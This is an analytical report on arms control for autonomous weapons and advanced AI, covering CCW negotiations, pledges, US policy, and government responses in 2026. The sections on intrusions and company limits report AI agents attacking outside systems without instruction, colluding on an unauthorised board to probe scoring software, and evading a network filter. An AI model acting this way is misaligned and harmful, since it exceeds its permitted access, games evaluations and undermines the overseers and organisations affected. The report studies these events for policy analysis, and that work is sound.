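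It is less clear where France and Germany stand, because both joined the 42 states that were ready to negotiate in September 2025. France told the meeting a year later that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. These positions may be compatible, because a government can be ready to negotiate an instrument without insisting that it be legally binding, especially if it wants the United States to take part.

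Ukraine depends on drones, yet Antena 3 includes it among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Its reasons are not clear. It may have expected a protocol to allow the weapons it uses, or to take effect only after the war. Its position also carried little risk, because a text adopted by consensus would have needed Russia's agreement. That position does not show that Ukraine would give up an autonomous weapon while Russia kept one.

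Other governments want the talks to continue but fear a premature rule. Singapore argued that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join. India did not want to stigmatise a technology or hinder research. Both arguments are reasonable, but they could justify waiting indefinitely, because the leading powers decide for themselves when they are ready to accept a rule.

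Supporters of a treaty say waiting is also risky, because autonomous weapons are relatively cheap and could spread quickly. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The Philippines added that the subject concerns everyone and should not be left mainly to the great military powers.

### A treaty outside the consensus rule

Supporters could try to begin negotiations without everyone's consent. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference that all states may attend. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. By September, 70 had expressed support for negotiations, but if six of them were unwilling to override Russia and the United States, the proposal would fail.

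Calling the conference would not remove the main obstacle either, because Russia could attend and argue that it still had a veto. Under Article 8, the conference adopts protocols the same way states adopted the convention in 1980, which was by consensus.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote when states fail to reach consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia also abstained and has not joined. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and renounced its signature in 2019. This shows that a major power can later join a treaty adopted by vote, but it is not a strong precedent because only one of the three did.

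Willing governments could also negotiate entirely on their own, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. They could write a clearer rule than the CCW is likely to produce and include the ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots argues that states which still value international law should go ahead even if others refuse. South Africa supports negotiations but has warned against moving them out of the CCW, because separate forums could divide governments further.

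A separate treaty could discourage its members from exporting the weapons and might, over time, increase the stigma attached to them, but it would do little to protect people in the wars where the weapons are spreading now. The five neighbours of Russia that have just left the mine ban would probably be reluctant to join. The two-year CCW mandate also gives cautious governments another reason to wait, so a separate treaty seems unlikely before 2028 unless campaigners persuade an influential country to lead it.

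### Voluntary pledges on military AI

Targeting support falls outside the CCW elements as long as a person approves each attack. Governments have dealt with it only through broad pledges, as predicted in the table. The most important is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Those that endorse it promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use military AI, test systems before deployment and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

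A government that followed the declaration would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would not have to stop using any system or tell anyone how often its officers reject the software's suggestions.

Support for voluntary principles has also weakened. About 60 governments endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The principles were not binding, so the burden of complying with them can hardly explain this decline. The American refusal more likely reflects a general change in policy, since the United States had led the effort in 2023.

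### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons has been Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the department can decide what level is appropriate for a particular weapon.

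Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. The officials check, for example, that the weapon can complete its attack within a set time and area, or stop and wait for instructions from its operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, including those that protect ships and bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that a person supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. The directive therefore treats weapons that target people more cautiously than defences against missiles, a distinction the CCW elements don't make. If an international rule made the same distinction, the United States would have to change less than one might expect from its opposition. But a treaty would take away the government's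 freedom to grant waivers and revise its own rule.

American policy has since put more weight on adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the technology. This is consistent with American diplomats' position in Geneva, where they accept existing law as the limit and resist anything stricter.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

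The leading powers have come closest to agreeing on a limit for military AI in the case of nuclear launch. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Biden and Xi's statement was more significant because it came from two rivals.

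The statement contained no inspections and did not define human control. It would not forbid a person from making the final decision based on an AI-generated warning, a list of options ranked by AI and an estimate of how little time remained. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not part of the statement.

The American record since then is mixed. In 2025 the United States and Russia both opposed the General Assembly's draft resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution covered more than the decision to launch, so a government could support the statement and still oppose the resolution. According to Antena 3, American officials said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but the discussion did not lead the United States to accept a binding treaty.

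The statement by Biden and Xi fits the prediction of a pledge between nuclear powers, although it covers only two of the nine. They probably gave up little by making it. A limit on AI in early warning would be a harder test, because faster analysis could give a president several more minutes to decide whether an attack is real.

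## How governments treat advanced AI models as a security threat

Armies own their drones and launch systems, but private companies build the most advanced AI models and sell access to many kinds of customers. The same model can help a hospital write software and help a criminal break into the hospital's computers. In 2026, some of these models broke into outside systems that their developers had not meant them to attack. That year is therefore a useful test of whether alarm about AI leads governments to restrict it.

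### Why a general model can be a weapon

Cyber attack is the main concern, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers break in as well as help programmers make repairs. A model can also run in many copies at once. If each copy has a 0.2 per cent chance of breaking into its target, 1,000 copies working independently have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. Defenders can run copies too, and can search their own code before anyone else sees it, so better models don't necessarily favour attackers. Organisations that are slow to repair their software are most at risk.

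OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release with its protective filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

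The institute's finding deserves more weight than OpenAI's, since a company may benefit from a reputation for powerful products. It also covers both the model's ability to attack and its tendency to do so. But customers don't get Astra without its filters, so the finding is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do with it.

Biological misuse is the second concern, because a model might supply knowledge that otherwise takes years of training. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This danger is harder to measure than cyber attack. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network, but they can't safely find out whether its advice would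 produce a working weapon, and anyone who followed the advice would still need materials and laboratory skill.

### Intrusions by AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber attacks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

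Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

Nobody had ordered these attacks, so there was no hostile intent, and Singer's formula would put the threat at zero unless it also counted a tendency to do harm. The intrusions were real events rather than predictions, but campaigners had no photographs of injured people like those that helped to ban landmines.

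### What governments did

The table lists the main official responses of 2026 and some laws that took effect that year. A measure counts as binding if a company or government is legally required to follow it.

| Date | Measure | Binding or voluntary | Aimed at military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California begins to require large developers to report serious safety incidents | Binding | No |
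| 2 August | The European Commission gains powers to enforce EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding | No, and purely military systems are exempt |
| 3–4 August | The White House reviews a plan for testing models before release | Voluntary | No |
| September | A US senator opens an investigation of OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission confirms one of several AI companies | No new rule | No |
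| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | Voluntary | Not specifically |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on AI safety | Voluntary | No |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | No power to regulate | Not specifically |
| By late October | China's internet regulator requires safety tests and protection against loss of control | Binding | No |
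| November | Developers must start registering under New York's RAISE Act, which takes full effect on 1 January 2027 | Binding | No |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories agree on deadlines | Voluntary | No |

The United States and the European Union had passed all their binding laws in the table before the July intrusions. The measures Washington added afterwards were voluntary, apart from the investigations. Even the Federal Trade Commission's investigation may not have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, because Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role.

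The EU has the strongest powers over civilian models. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand information from developers, fine them, test their models and order a model off the market. But the act doesn't apply to AI that armed forces use only for military purposes, so a European army could use a model that the Commission had banned from sale.

The White House plan for testing, by contrast, only invites companies to submit a model up to 30 days before its public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The accord of 29 September covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as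 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord became more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in the summer. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore, but the company hires the auditor and breaks no law if it ignores the findings.

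Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests the administration sees AI as a national security issue. So far, that has not led it to impose rules on the developers.

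Five months is a short time to judge governments by. The test ban came nine years after the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that caused so much alarm. The events of 2026 are good evidence that alarm doesn't quickly produce binding rules in the country with the leading AI companies, but weak evidence about what that country will do by 2035.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government then published its own account of what they had settled. Both accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

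In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He was due in Shenzhen the following week for Trump and Xi's third meeting that year. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* says the meeting was meant to advance the dialogue.

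The channel is a confidence-building measure and does not restrict any AI model, but it could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems during a test. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked. A prompt call from Washington could make them less suspicious of American intentions, if they believed it.

The US government can use a hotline to explain an AI incident only if it knows what happened. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that address this have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord doesn't require companies to report to regulators either. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took until 20 July to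 discover that its own agents had probably carried out an attack that ended on 13 July. The government therefore could not have explained the attack over a hotline during the intervening week.

Lee and Hedlin add that the main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. China regulates its companies more strictly, but several ministries and agencies share the job of supervising them, so the government may also struggle to work out quickly what a model has done.

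### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies restricted their models faster than governments did. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and extended its pauses in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

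These decisions had real drawbacks for OpenAI, but they differ from arms control because the company can reverse them at any time and its competitors don't have to adopt them. Some also resemble denial. OpenAI gives Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This keeps a dangerous tool from criminals without requiring OpenAI or the testers to give it up.

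Competition also weakens promises to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in this position faces much the same choice as a state in the two-state game, since stopping alone would let a rival get ahead. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and made an easier promise than stopping, which was to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators.

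### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government used an exceptional security power against Anthropic, an AI company that wanted to limit the use of its model. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using the model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

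The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records each side's reasons. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

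Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February. But he objected that Anthropic wanted a say in military decisions, and told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

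Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March with the order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. She noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. The limits on Claude's use were also purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

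The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority feared that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

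Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a risk. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court majority in Washington was more concerned that the company could build restrictions into Claude's design. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

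The second ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

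Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander can't plan an operation around software that may refuse to take part, and voters can't remove the head of a company as they can a president. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's February order did.

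The Anthropic dispute may discourage other companies from asking for limits at all. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that no company could promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to blacklisting, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

This is discouraging evidence for the strong form of the claim. The United States, a leading military power, was unwilling to let its supplier Anthropic rule out two uses of AI, even though a US directive already restricts autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms would have limited the government's freedom to grant waivers, as a treaty would, but they would have bound only the United States. A government could reject such a limit and still accept one that also applied to China.

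### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Some people want governments to stop developers from building the most dangerous models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and people from opposing political sides, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

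The main argument for a ban is that superintelligence might escape its makers' control, in which case the country that built it would suffer along with everyone else. In the two-state game, V, the gain from having a weapon alone, was always positive. Here it could be negative. Let B be what a state gains if it controls the superintelligence, D what it loses if it doesn't, and p the chance that it loses control. Then

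V = (1 − p)B − pD

V is negative when p is greater than B/(B + D). With the illustrative values B = 100 and D = 900, a government should refuse to build superintelligence if it thinks the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent, even if no rival would punish it for building one. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent would expect a gain of 90.

The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on p, which nobody knows how to measure. In 1945, governments could see that the atomic bomb worked and who controlled it. With superintelligence, two governments could agree on how terrible a loss of control would be and still disagree about whether to take the risk. A government that expected its rival to build superintelligence anyway might also prefer to build it first because it trusted its own engineers more.

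The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty explains how a ban would work, which the statement doesn't. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to declare them and accept monitoring. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit. A Chinese company can rent up to 760 without needing an American licence, and 760 would reach the limit in 38 days.

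With a limit on computing, inspectors don't have to decide which models count as superintelligent. But the limit becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after five years a training run just below the limit could produce a model that would have needed about 180 times as much computing at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, including research into more efficient training.

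The research ban is the hardest part of the draft treaty to defend. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they may miss a better training method that begins as an idea in one person's notebook. Governments would have to watch researchers closely, and an authoritarian state could use the treaty as an excuse to watch everyone else. The ban would also stop work that might lead to new medicines. Its supporters can reply that the draft leaves existing AI applications in use and that a delay in research is a minor harm compared with possible extinction, but the second argument convinces only people who already think the probability of extinction is substantial.

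An equal limit on new models could also keep China behind if the United States had the better models when the treaty began. China might come to resent this, as Japan resented its lower rank under the naval treaties. China might be more willing to stop if its leaders believed the next generation of models would be dangerous to whoever built it.
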